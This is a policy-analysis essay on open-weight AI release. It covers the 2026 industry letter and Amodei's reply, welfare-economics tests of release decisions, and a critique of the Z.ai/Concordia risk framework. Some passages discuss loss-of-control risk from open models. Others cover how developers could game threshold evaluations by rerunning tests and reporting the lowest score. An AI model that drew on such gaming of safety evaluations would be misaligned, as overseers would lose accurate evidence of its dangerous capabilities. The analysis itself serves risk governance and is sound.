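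Reports conflicted over whether OpenAI had signed, mainly because they described different days. The launch version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signers, not including OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing and would gain most from a crackdown. A day later, TechRadar published *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Google first abstained, then signed over the weekend. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 270 signers as of 3 August, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

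### Amodei's answer

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

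The two sides are close on distillation. The signers defend it as a normal technique but accept targeted rules against unlawful copying, and Amodei agrees with them. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration takes a similar position, treating small or authorised distillation as normal and large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts as theft.

Amodei and the signers disagree more about safety. Amodei thought open access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years. The signers take their example from software, where a person who finds a flaw can often help fix it. So their argument may hold for some kinds of hacking but not for biology.

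They also differ over when to act. The signers want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release, when the developer can still withhold the weights. But he accepts that testing would be effective only if it were global, which means China would have to take part. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that governments could admit only tested models to their markets. Criminals would ignore such a rule, as they would a ban, but it would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to make their models safer.

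The administration has so far avoided a ban. In August it left open models out of its voluntary framework for AI developers, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By mid-October it had not used distillation as grounds to put any Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). In November it restricted remote access to advanced US chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). This restriction is closer to Amodei's first proposal than to a ban on models.

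### Commercial interests

The Decoder reports that Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and said it was mostly about money and market power. Both sides stood to gain from the policies they favoured. Open models need chips to run, so wider use of them could raise Nvidia's sales, as Shepard (2026) points out. Microsoft rents out servers to run them on. Developers of open models benefit more slowly. Jamison and Yu find that the benefit comes largely from learning how other people adapt a model and using that to improve the next one.

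Anthropic sells closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect US companies from competition, though he said this had never been his goal. His proposals on chips and distillation would also hold back Chinese rivals, and the chip controls would reduce Nvidia's sales.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it used fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei replied that many of the rules his company supports exempt smaller firms or less capable models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Kahn accepts that rules are often easier for large companies, but notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. That comparison is less reassuring for open models, because a capable one might fail a test that required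 it to stay safe after hostile fine-tuning, however careful its developer was. Nobody yet knows how to make safeguards that last, so applying such a test to everyone could effectively ban the most capable open models.

Nvidia would probably favour open weights whether or not they helped defenders, and Anthropic would have reason to doubt them either way. Their commercial motives don't make their arguments wrong, but neither company's opinion is much evidence. Statements against a company's interest are slightly better evidence. Amodei opposed a ban that would have helped his business. OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026), yet they signed the letter. Signing did them little harm, though, and both also publish some open models. Tests by institutes that sell no models, such as CAISI and UK AISI, are better evidence than any of these statements.

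### Gains, risks and influence

The table shows what each group could gain or lose from open releases, and how much influence it had in the July debate.

| Group | What it gains | What it risks | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of open models | Users, and ideas for the next model | Lost sales and help to rivals | Strong: Meta and Mistral signed |
| Chip and cloud firms | More demand for computing | Little directly | Strong: Nvidia and Microsoft signed at launch |
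| Start-ups | Cheap models they can adapt | Attacks they can't afford to defend against | Strong: many signed |
| Researchers | Access to a model's internals | Little directly | Some: a few research groups signed |
| Users in poorer countries | Lower prices and models in neglected languages | Fraud and attacks, often with less protection | Very little |
| Closed-model firms | Research they can learn from | Customers and the power to set prices | Strong: OpenAI and Google signed, and Anthropic replied |
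| Defenders | Private tools for testing and investigation | More frequent and faster attacks | Strong for security companies, weak for hospital staff and volunteers |
| Victims of fraud or attack | Perhaps cheaper or safer services | Savings, privacy and work | None as a group |
| The public in a rare catastrophe | A share of the general benefits | Their lives | Only through governments |

Victims of sexual-image abuse had no organised voice in the letter either. Part of the reason is that a start-up already knows an open model will save it money, whereas someone who will lose their savings to a scam next year doesn't know it yet and has no reason to join a campaign.

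One person or organisation can belong to several groups. A hospital may use one open model on its records and another to defend its network, and still lose a week's work to an attacker using a third.

### Externalities

An externality is a harm or benefit that an action brings to people who neither take part in it nor get paid for it. Pollution is the usual example of a harmful one. Open release has both kinds, because the developer doesn't compensate victims or collect most of what users gain, such as the savings Nagle and Yue estimated.

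The developer may therefore publish models it should withhold, or the reverse. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars, relative to keeping each model closed.

| | Developer | Users | Victims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +5 | +30 | −20 | +15 |
| Model B | +5 | +10 | −20 | −5 |
| Model C | −2 | +30 | −5 | +23 |

A developer that considers only its own column releases A and B and withholds C. Releasing A is the right decision, but B does more harm than good, and C would have been the best release of the three.

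Closed-model firms also lose income when customers switch to open models, but most of that money stays with the customers. Fraud also transfers money, but an assessor has no reason to count the thief's gain as a benefit.

### The Pareto and Kaldor–Hicks tests

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The open release of a capable model will almost never pass this test. If the release adds any harm, someone suffers a fraud or an attack that would not have happened otherwise, and even a harmless model takes some income from a competitor.

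The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test in 1939. A change passes Kaldor's version if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. In money, this means:

Sum of the winners' gains − sum of the losers' losses > 0

Model A passes because the developer and users gain $35 million, which is more than the $20 million the victims lose. The winners could compensate the victims in full and keep $15 million, but the test doesn't require them to pay. If they did, and every victim accepted the payment as full compensation, the release would become a Pareto improvement.

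People harmed by the misuse of open-weight models will seldom be compensated. The criminal is often anonymous or abroad, and victims rarely learn which model the criminal used. Even if they did, they would have to show that another model would not have served the criminal as well. Open licences such as the MIT licence also disclaim the developer's liability. If the misuse causes a pandemic, nobody can compensate the people who die.

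Nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so a defender of open release can argue that it is acceptable if everyone can expect to benefit overall. Road traffic arguably passes this Pareto test based on expectations. Open release passes only if the people who bear the risks also get enough of the benefits. Suppose someone saves $50 a year through cheaper services and faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000 to a scam. The expected loss is $10, so this person could reasonably accept the release beforehand. But a pensioner who saves only $2 and faces a 1-in-200 chance of the same loss expects to lose $48 overall.

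The usual defence of Kaldor–Hicks is that a society makes many such choices, so people who lose from one will gain from others. This is plausible if the losses fall on different people each time, but much less so if each new hacking model mainly endangers the same hospitals with old equipment.

### Weighting gains by income

The Kaldor–Hicks test counts a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. Distributional weights change this by counting a dollar for more if it goes to a poorer person. A simple version is:

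Weight = $50,000 ÷ the group's average income

This assumes that an extra dollar matters twice as much to someone with half the income. The table applies the weights to another invented release.

| Group | Gain or loss | Average income | Weight | Weighted gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of chip and cloud firms | +$50 million | $200,000 | 0.25 | +12.5 |
| Start-ups and their customers | +$30 million | $50,000 | 1 | +30 |
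| Users in poorer countries | +$5 million | $10,000 | 5 | +25 |
| Fraud victims | −$60 million | $25,000 | 2 | −120 |
| Total | +$25 million | | | −52.5 |

The release passes the Kaldor–Hicks test by $25 million but fails once the assessor adds weights. Weights don't always count against release, however. The weighted total would rise to zero if users in poorer countries gained $15.5 million instead of $5 million, or if the victims earned about $44,000. An assessor therefore has to find out who the users and victims are, and the signers' general promise of broadly shared benefits doesn't identify them.

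The weights also understate large individual losses, because each further dollar lost hurts more as a person gets poorer. Suppose the $60 million comes from 6,000 people who each lose $10,000 out of $25,000. Under the same assumption about income, each loss is about 28% worse than the weight of 2 implies.

Some economists would rather choose the policy with the largest unweighted net benefit and compensate the losers through taxes and welfare payments. That is reasonable within a country whose tax system reaches them, but it does little for victims in countries that receive none of the revenue.

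### Liability, insurance, levies and a say

If courts made developers pay for all the harm their models caused, a developer would no longer publish Model B. But it would also withhold Model A, because it would pay $20 million to the victims and keep only $5 million of the gains. Full liability would make developers bear the harm to others without letting them capture the benefits to others. Brooks argues in AI Frontiers that the law is inherently unfavourable to open developers, who have no custody of their models and share responsibility with many others downstream. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones. Liability for negligence looks better, because a developer would pay only if it had skipped reasonable precautions, such as testing a copy after hostile fine-tuning. But victims of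 a careful developer's model would get nothing.

An insured victim can recover money without proving which model the criminal used. But companies that insure against hacking pay the premiums themselves, so insurance spreads the loss among potential victims instead of moving it to those who gain from open-weight releases. Insurance also fails in a catastrophe, when everyone claims at once. Even at $1 million per death, a pandemic that killed 30 million people would cost $30 trillion, far more than insurers could pay.

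A levy on chips or cloud computing would collect money from companies that gain from open models, without anyone having to trace an attack. A government could spend the money on faster software fixes, DNA screening or payments to fraud victims. In the last table, taking $60 million of the $80 million gained by the first two groups would cover the victims' losses and leave nobody worse off. But careful and careless developers would pay at the same rate, so the levy would not reward precautions. People running closed models would pay too, which is fair only if the fund also covers harm from those models.

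The people exposed could also have a say before release. A regulator could consult hospitals, consumer groups and volunteer software maintainers, or use a citizens' assembly of the kind Greenblatt suggested. This might reveal harms that a developer had overlooked. But it would not protect a minority that most people were willing to expose to harm, and a national body would not represent victims abroad.

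For frequent harms such as fraud, the most practical arrangement is probably a levy that can compensate victims, combined with liability for negligence to encourage precautions. For a pandemic, compensation comes too late for most victims, so prevention and giving people a say in advance matter much more.

### Concentration of power

Keeping models closed also harms people, or may later. The signers warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for opening models is that it prevents a mass concentration of power and treats the technology as a public good, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Economists define a public good as something people can use without leaving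 less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. Published weights fit this definition well, so they are available to fraudsters as well as village schools.

A company that controls a model everyone needs can raise its price, decide what it will refuse to do, or cut customers off, and the company's government can force it to do any of these. Three providers account for about 88% of US companies' use of AI through APIs in their products and operations, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, one of the letter's first signers. After the US restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June, the British government began to study how much losing the best US models would harm the country, Kahn reports. The danger is greater for people whose own government is hostile. *Why Open-Weight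 AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* calls open models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism, though an authoritarian government can download the same models and usually has more computers than the activists do.

Amodei agrees that AI tends to concentrate power, but he attributes this to the amount of computing it needs. According to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, he thinks open weights merely shift power to whoever has the most chips. A village school doesn't have the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3.

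This objection is only partly right, because the school can rent access from a company that hosts the model, and can keep the same model but switch hosts if it dislikes the company's rules. It could also run a smaller open model. But chip makers keep their power, and users still depend on a few developers for the next model. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that China was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights.

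Amodei would rely more on institutions such as courts to limit the power of AI companies. Where these institutions work well, they can do a good deal about prices and unfair treatment, but they are little help to a foreign customer or to someone whose government controls the courts. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) is sceptical of both camps and argues that two apparently contradictory letters from the AI industry point toward the same future.

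The harm from concentration depends on how many good open models remain. If a government banned all of them, customers would lose their main alternative to a few closed providers, so Seger's argument is a serious objection to a general ban. It is a much weaker reason to publish one more model with dangerous abilities when people can already choose among several safer ones.

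## The Z.ai and Concordia AI framework: red lines or an overall balance

Most of the developers in the earlier cases chose their own stopping point, and few published it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) listed no public safety framework for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. A year later Z.ai published one for open-weight models, written with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* tells developers to suspend a release that crosses a red line, and to weigh the added risk of a release against its added benefit. These two tests could conflict if a model crossed a red line but was useful enough for its added benefit to outweigh its added risk.

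### The benefits it lists

The framework covers only models whose abilities in dangerous fields approach or match the best available. It first lists four groups of benefits from open weights. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, researchers can study models and repeat experiments, and more people can adapt models to their own languages, private data or security work. Open weights also spread power beyond a few companies and countries. Z.ai and Concordia AI add that these benefits don't determine whether any particular model should be released.

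Z.ai and Concordia AI cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk, although the report applies this only to models too weak to be dangerous.

### Four dimensions and one judgment

In Z.ai and Concordia's framework, a "red line" is an unacceptable outcome in a field such as hacking, biological weapons or mass manipulation, and a "yellow line" is an early warning of such an outcome. Both terms come from a companion framework for AI in general, which Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For open models, Z.ai and Concordia want a wider safety margin, which the developer sets by considering four dimensions.

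| Dimension | What the developer examines | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what rules | Anyone can run it anywhere without monitoring |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets the model at once |
| Enabling capability | Which of the model's abilities make the harm possible | The developer must count what a well-funded attacker could add by fine-tuning |
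| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders get the model too |

The framework sorts attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of an AI company. A model's developer can't dismiss an attack just because only a professional team could do the fine-tuning, since that team can post its altered model online for ordinary users to download.

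A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. None of the four dimensions has a unit of measurement, and Z.ai and Concordia advise a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each. By contrast, signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise clear and measurable thresholds for each risk they identify, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

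Under the framework, the same model can be acceptable in a resilient society and unacceptable in a fragile one. This makes sense for a hosted service, which a company can offer in some countries and not in others, but published weights reach every country. If most DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for one that doesn't, and the resulting epidemic won't stay in that supplier's country. For harms that cross borders, the developer should probably judge resilience by the weakest defences an attacker could reach.

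Because the threshold depends on society's resilience, it also reflects one kind of benefit. If a model helps defenders fix software, society can absorb more risk, so the threshold rises. Better medical research or cheaper software does not raise it.

### What each zone permits

The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
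| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even after someone modifies the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with precautions by the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, approve users for specific purposes, or host the model while deciding about the weights |
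| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release until a new evaluation |

After releasing a model, a developer may find that it belongs in the red zone, perhaps because someone has built better tools around it. The developer can't withdraw the weights, so the framework relies on measures by others, such as hosting sites. A green rating therefore has to hold for whatever people are likely to do with the model later.

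The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. Most of the precautions that make a yellow model tolerable, such as vetting users and monitoring them, end when the weights become public. If a staged release ends in publication, something must have moved the model into the green zone first. Users might have installed fixes for the flaws it can exploit, or tests might have shown that the developer overestimated its capabilities. Z.ai and Concordia don't require the developer to name such a condition before the first stage.

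### Where weighing enters

The zone table does not include benefits. The instruction to weigh added risk against added benefit appears in a passage on choosing between staged release, structured access and controlled downloads. The most natural reading is that a developer weighs benefits when deciding how to release a yellow model, but not when deciding whether to release a red one.

The lines between these zones depend on the developer, which sets the margin of safety by judgment. A developer that badly wants to publish can take an optimistic view of society's defences, which places the model in the yellow zone and avoids the strict suspension that crossing the red line would trigger. Z.ai and Concordia also accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model, partly because their risk tolerance differs.

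### The case for vetoes

A veto leaves a developer less room to rationalise a release, because the decision doesn't depend on its estimate of the benefits. Suppose a company without a veto weighs an estimated 60 units of added harm against 50 of added benefit. If its managers raise the benefit estimate by a quarter, to 62.5, the balance favours release, and nobody can show that they are wrong because developers rarely measure benefits.

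A veto also doesn't require measuring harms and benefits on a common scale. A company that refuses to help anyone start a pandemic doesn't have to decide how many deaths cheaper software would justify. Rights-based limits on image models likewise avoid that kind of comparison.

The case for a veto is also much stronger when the harm would be permanent and very large. An irreversible release isn't enough to justify one, because every open release is irreversible, even if the model is harmless. Like maximin, a veto on such harm depends only on the worst outcome, but it applies to a few outcomes instead of every decision.

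Some people would set broad red lines. Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

It is less clear whether companies keep to their vetoes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes most company safety policies as if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. The paper notes that these commitments are largely untested and might not hold under pressure.

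Outsiders can't rely much on a limit that a company may redraw as its own model approaches it, although a rewrite can make the rules stricter. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra came close to the "Critical" level in hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level and that it needed stronger safeguards for release. The policy's highest threshold therefore set a condition for release instead of ruling it out.

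### Two models on either side of a line

Suppose a company forbids the release of any model that scores 50% or more on a 200-question test of dangerous laboratory skills. The benefit and harm figures are invented, and harm rises in step with the score.

| Model | Score | Added benefit | Added harm | Net | Veto alone | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.5% | 70 | 49.5 | +20.5 | Permits | Releases |
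| B | 50.5% | 70 | 50.5 | +19.5 | Forbids | Withholds nothing: releases |
| C | 45% | 10 | 45 | −35 | Permits | Withholds |

Models A and B differ by two questions, yet the company may publish one and must withhold the other. This is a cliff effect, in which a tiny difference in the evidence greatly changes the outcome. The gap is also too small to be meaningful. With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the two models could easily swap places on a new set of questions.

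The same error also lets dangerous models pass. A model that would average 53% over many such tests will score below 50%, and so pass, on about one test in five. If the company runs three versions of the test and reports the lowest score, the model passes about half the time. A veto therefore shifts commercial pressure from how benefits are estimated to how the test is run.

Because a veto doesn't weigh benefits, it can err in both directions. It permits model C, which does far more harm than good, and forbids model B, which does more good than harm. It also ignores what is lost by withholding a model. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) describes how Hugging Face's investigators used GLM-5.2, which a strict red line on hacking could have kept from them.

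Where a red line is set can also look arbitrary. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index. Such an index doesn't measure how much a model could help someone build weapons, so the comparison doesn't prove that either company was wrong. But nobody outside the companies could tell whether they were applying similar limits.

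Another choice is whether a veto should require proof that a model is dangerous or proof that it is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, Anthropic warned that it might soon be unable to rule out the next level of danger in its own models. Requiring proof of danger will miss some dangerous models, but requiring proof of safety may soon block every leading model.

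### Ten releases that each pass

Balancing can fail in a different way. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.2%, and no one would accept a chance above 1% for any benefit on offer. Ten developers then publish one model each. Each release brings 12 units of benefit and raises the chance by 0.15 percentage points, which the assessors count as 10 units of harm.

| Releases so far | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Net value of the latest release | Decision |
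|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | | |
| 1 | 0.35% | +2 | Approve |
| 5 | 0.95% | +2 | Approve |
| 6 | 1.1% | +2 | Approve |
| 10 | 1.7% | +2 | Approve |

At 1.7% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 16%, up from 2% at the start. Nobody would have agreed to this, yet every assessor followed the method correctly. Assessing all ten releases together wouldn't help, because the total is still +20. In the sum, the tenth increase in risk counts as no worse than the first, but the people in the example care about the total risk.

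Careless assessors can do worse. If each developer dismisses 0.15 points as "negligible" and records zero, it will approve a release with only 1 unit of benefit. Ten such releases would bring 10 units of benefit and 100 units of harm. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes a related criticism of developers that judge their own releases, calling the standard a "moving target".

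A cap on total risk would stop the sixth release, but its developer could fairly complain that the model was no more dangerous than the first one. Developers would also have a reason to publish early, before others used up the allowance, and somebody would have to track the total across companies and countries. Z.ai and Concordia AI recognise that small risks compound, and ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold should move. A developer can change the threshold for its own models, but it can't block other developers' releases.

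### Tiered release in *Beyond the Binary*

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote *Beyond the Binary* in July 2025 and posted it more widely in February 2026. The paper proposes tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has a clear scientific benefit, researchers could apply for approval to download it, much as they apply for genetic data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. A model that no tier makes safe "must not be released at all".

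In this scheme, benefits can justify a restricted release of a dangerous model, but not a public one. That rule is clearer than Z.ai and Concordia's instruction to weigh risks against benefits. The proposal also puts the burden of proof on the developer and calls for government AI safety institutes to lead the work on thresholds. But it doesn't give numbers for the tiers either, so it leaves open where to draw the lines.

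Approved downloads are riskier than the comparison with medical data implies. If 200 institutions hold the weights and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

One leak turns a restricted release into an open one. Sandboxes avoid this, though they rule out some research and cost money to run. A sandbox is probably the better choice for a model near a red line.

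### When another company's release moves the line

A limit can also depend on what other companies have done. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which it was still applying to Astra in September 2026, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

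This brings marginal risk into a system of fixed thresholds, which makes sense because strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if criminals can use an equally dangerous one elsewhere. METR (2025) applies similar reasoning to theft in a sample safety framework, based mainly on the EU's code, for an imaginary developer. One set of security measures applies only to models at least as capable as some open-weight model already on the market, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download.

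The danger is that exceptions build on one another. One company might relax its rules because of a rival, and a third might then relax its own because of both, with each finding that its change doesn't meaningfully increase risk. OpenAI's last condition slows this, but only slightly if the rival has published its weights without lasting safeguards, since almost any precaution is more protective than none. The public announcement is more useful because it lets outsiders dispute the claim that the risks have changed.

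The Z.ai and Concordia AI framework bases the amount of testing partly on how a model compares with other companies' best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified evaluation. This saves effort, but a model isn't safe just because it is well behind the best closed models, as the debate over gpt-oss showed.

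### Whether a hybrid works

A hybrid would forbid release when a model risks one of a few catastrophic outcomes, and weigh benefits against harms in all other cases. In the laboratory test example, it would stop model C, which the veto alone let through. It would still stop model B, so the cliff remains. That is tolerable if there are few red lines and the outcomes they guard against are bad enough, since wrongly releasing such a model does far more harm than wrongly delaying it.

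Choosing between a line at 50% and one at 60% still means weighing the harms each would prevent against the benefits it would sacrifice. But a body that doesn't sell models can do that weighing in advance, before anyone knows whose model the line will block. It can also allow for measurement error. To give a model with a true score of 50% no more than a 5% chance of passing the 200-question test, the maximum passing score should be about 44%.

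The rule should also address cases where developers point out that an equally dangerous open model already exists. It could exempt a model that scores no higher in the dangerous field than the best existing open model, after testers have given both the same hostile fine-tuning. Exempting models that score even a little higher would allow a series like the ten releases above. The exemption shouldn't cover a model that runs on much cheaper hardware, since that could give many more people the same ability.

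Pandemic weapons are the clearest case for a veto, because the deaths are permanent, defence is slow, and vaccine researchers could use a restricted version of the model. Hacking is harder to judge, because defenders need the same abilities and most victims can recover. Weighing risks against benefits seems better for most hacking, perhaps with a veto for attacks that could shut down power or water for millions of people. Fraud happens often enough for assessors to count cases and correct their estimates, so it doesn't need a red line for catastrophic risk.

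Z.ai and Concordia AI's framework is roughly this kind of hybrid, but its vetoes cover more risks, including large-scale manipulation, where the evidence of harm is harder to interpret. More importantly, it lets the developer set the margin for each model, whereas a hybrid works only if the veto stays fixed while risks below it are weighed against benefits.

### Omissions and authorship

The framework leaves out the risk of AI escaping human control and broader risks to society, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes them worse than closed release does. It provides for adding them if such evidence appears. But nobody can shut down every copy of an open model that misbehaves, and Greenblatt thought open weights could both raise and lower the risk of losing control, which is a reason to assess it. Leaving this risk out is also inconsistent with the red lines the framework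 adopts from the companion document, which include loss of control.

The framework calls for developers to weigh benefits but gives no steps for measuring them, the same gap that Kapoor and colleagues left in 2024. It doesn't address whether the people who gain from a release also bear the risk, and it treats responsibility for harm from modified models as an open question. The developer decides whether to release a model, and no outside body can stop the release.

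Five of the eight named contributors work for Concordia and three for Z.ai, which has an obvious interest in the subject. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, argued that security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Concordia also has commercial ties to open developers. DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), though the fee didn't depend on the results and DeepSeek couldn't change them.

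The framework still has some value despite these interests, because Z.ai has endorsed lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and tests after hostile fine-tuning, both of which could delay its releases. Its interest matters most where the framework leaves room for discretion. The framework presents GLM-5.3's staged release as an example of good practice, although Z.ai had announced the length of the wait in advance. It doesn't say which zone the model was in. If GLM-5.3 was yellow when the wait began, Z.ai should be able to explain what had made it green two weeks later.
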